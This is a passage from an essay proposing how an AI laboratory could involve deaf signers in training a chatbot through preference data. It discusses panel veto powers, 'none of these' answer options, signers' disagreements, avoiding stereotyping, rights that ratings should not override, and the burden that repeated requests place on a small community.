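6. The laboratory keeps the signers' results separate from everyone else's and looks for disagreements among signers.
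7. Signers try the revised chatbot on questions of their own and report whether its advice worked.
8. The panel decides whether to object. The laboratory publishes the results in sign language and in writing, including disagreements and any proposals it refused.

Each step costs time or money, and several face objections that better surveys alone would not answer.

### What the panel could block

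The laboratory should settle the panel's powers first, because it will be much less willing to grant them once it has a launch date. The agreement could let the panel block the use of signers' contributions in training, changes to how the chatbot answers questions about deaf people's access to services, and claims that deaf people approved the product. The panel need not have the power to stop the whole chatbot, since most of its users have other needs. Even this limited veto would go further than anything Google has described for its sign-language advisory committee.

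A veto can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. A signer who can't get an interpreter might want a feature that the panel opposes. Atwell and colleagues surveyed deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and almost none of them opposed developing sign-language technologies altogether. The agreement could require the panel to publish its reasons and let each block expire after six months unless the panel renews it. The laboratory would have time to fix the problem, and other signers could argue with the panel.

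Deaf associations could choose half the panel, and the laboratory could draw the other half by lot from signers who volunteer. The associations know the law and have experience negotiating with institutions, but their leaders may not share their members' views, and many signers may not belong to an association. People chosen by lot may need training and more time to prepare, but they don't depend on an association or the laboratory for their seats.

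### Asking about problems before answers

An open question such as "What should we improve?" may produce few useful answers. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions that were unusable in a constitution. But examples can steer people towards what the researchers already had in mind. The laboratory could show signers real conversations, with the users' permission, then ask what went wrong and what kinds of conversation were missing.

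Signers may say that the chatbot's advice about interpreters is wrong, that its English is too difficult, or that they want to sign their questions. Training on preferences would help with the advice and perhaps the English, but it would not let the chatbot understand signing. The laboratory should pass requests that this training can't meet to the people who can act on them, and report what they did. Otherwise it would be accepting only the answers that suited its existing plan, even though it had asked an open question.

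Opinions about an unfamiliar product are also unreliable. A signer might like a clear, friendly answer about booking an interpreter, then find out a week later that the hospital doesn't accept bookings that way. Kirk and colleagues let people try live models but had them rate the answers immediately. Signers in this procedure could use the revised chatbot for a month and report back after an appointment. If their opinions changed, the laboratory should give more weight to the later ones.

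### Signing an answer and rejecting the rest

Letting people respond in sign would include those who find writing difficult, whom written surveys tend to miss, but it would make anonymity harder. The participants in *STELA* appeared on video with two letters in place of their names, but in a small deaf community the translator may recognise a signer's face. The laboratory could let each person choose among several translators, keep the videos from its own staff, and delete them once the signer had approved the translation.

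A signer who thinks every answer is bad also needs a way to say so. Developers could add "none of these" as an option and fix its reward at zero. Suppose answer A tells a patient to bring a relative and answer B recommends an app. If 80% of signers prefer "none of these" to A and 90% prefer it to B, the formula used for ordinary comparisons gives A a reward of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 and B a reward of ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. A still scores higher than B, but both are below zero, so the developers know they need a better answer.

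Signers could then supply an answer that explains whom to call, how far ahead to call, and what to do if the hospital refuses. Other signers would compare it with the existing options. If they disliked it too, the laboratory would learn that one person's solution didn't suit the others.

### When signers disagree

No group speaks with one voice, and deaf signers are no exception. Suppose the laboratory asks whether the chatbot should mention a sign-to-text app as an alternative to an interpreter for a routine appointment. In an invented result, 30 of the 60 signers find writing difficult and 30 write comfortably:

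| | Want the app mentioned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find writing difficult | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Write comfortably | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| All signers | 33 of 60 | 55% |

Overall, signers appear almost evenly divided, but most people in each half agree with each other. The difference of 50 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 people in each half, however, the laboratory could easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 points. It should choose a few comparisons in advance rather than search through dozens of subgroups until one looks different.

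The two halves might want different things because they have different alternatives. Someone who writes comfortably can type a note to the receptionist, whereas someone who doesn't may have only the app on a day without an interpreter. The chatbot could explain how to get an interpreter and mention the app as a fallback. The laboratory should still publish the disagreement, because a hospital manager who saw only the compromise might think signers in general were happy with the app.

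### Using group preferences without stereotyping

Many deaf people don't sign and would have no use for an interpreter, but once the laboratory learns how signers differ from other users, it may be tempted to treat every deaf person as a typical signer. All four communities in *STELA* agreed that a chatbot should not make assumptions about a user. The laboratory could follow this rule by using what it has learned about signers only when a user mentions signing and the question makes it relevant.

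The laboratory could test this with pairs of questions that are identical except that one mentions deafness. Mentioning deafness should not change the length or difficulty of a pasta recipe, but it should change an answer about a hospital visit. Signers should decide which subjects need a different answer, because a hearing researcher might not realise that noise in a restaurant matters to someone who lip-reads but not to two friends signing.

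### Claims that no vote should decide

Raters' preferences should not decide what a chatbot tells people about their rights. If the law entitles a patient to an interpreter, the chatbot should say so even if most raters, deaf or hearing, preferred an answer about an app. The same applies to confidentiality and to a patient's right to understand a treatment before agreeing to it. Settling these questions by pooling ratings would make a person's rights depend on how many other people cared about them.

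Rights can also protect people from a majority of signers. Many signers might want a chatbot to discourage parents from choosing a cochlear implant for a deaf child. Parents still need accurate information about sign language and about what the operation can and cannot do. Bergman and colleagues found that some of their community rules were in tension with human rights or legal standards. They argue that developers may sometimes have to follow experts instead.

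A company could abuse this exception by calling any unwelcome request a legal or safety problem. To prevent that, the laboratory and the panel could agree, before anyone sees the results, on a list of claims that no vote can change. Lawyers would check what the law requires, and deaf organisations could point out rights that hospitals often ignore. If the laboratory later wanted to add to the list, it would have to explain its reasons publicly.

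### How much to ask of a small community

Asking 60 people for six hours each at $75 an hour would cost $27,000 in pay, plus the cost of translators and the panel. A large AI company can easily afford this, but the community may not have enough time and patience for repeated requests. In a country with 5,000 signers, five laboratories that each recruited 60 different people would need 300 people, or 6% of all signers. The laboratories would probably keep asking the same well-known advisers instead.

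Laboratories could share a panel of signers and publish their results, so that companies didn't repeat each other's questions. Hearing raters could do more of the rating on subjects where their choices had matched signers', and AI judges could apply criteria that signers had written. Laboratories should make these savings only after signers have chosen the problems and set the criteria, because automating those steps too would mean guessing again what deaf people want.

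Good pay may also discourage people who hope for more work from criticising the laboratory. Paying them in full even if they reject every answer or leave early would reduce this pressure, and so would having an outside organisation choose whom to invite next time.

### Making refusal visible

Taking part can make people more favorable to a technology, as it did in the focus groups and survey on avatars by Kipp and colleagues. The laboratory might mistake this for proof that it had solved the problem, or use photographs of the workshops to sell the chatbot to hospitals. Participants should therefore be free to criticize the result in public, and the laboratory should need their permission to use their names or faces in promotion. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants spoke for particular demographic groups, and a laboratory that has heard from 60 signers should be at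 least as careful about whom it says they represent.

Some signers will decline to take part because they object to the whole project, and others because they are busy. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise when people deliberately refuse to take part. The laboratory could publish how many people it invited, how many declined, and any reasons they gave. If 140 of 200 invited signers declined because the panel had no veto, knowing this would greatly change how readers interpret the opinions of the other 60.
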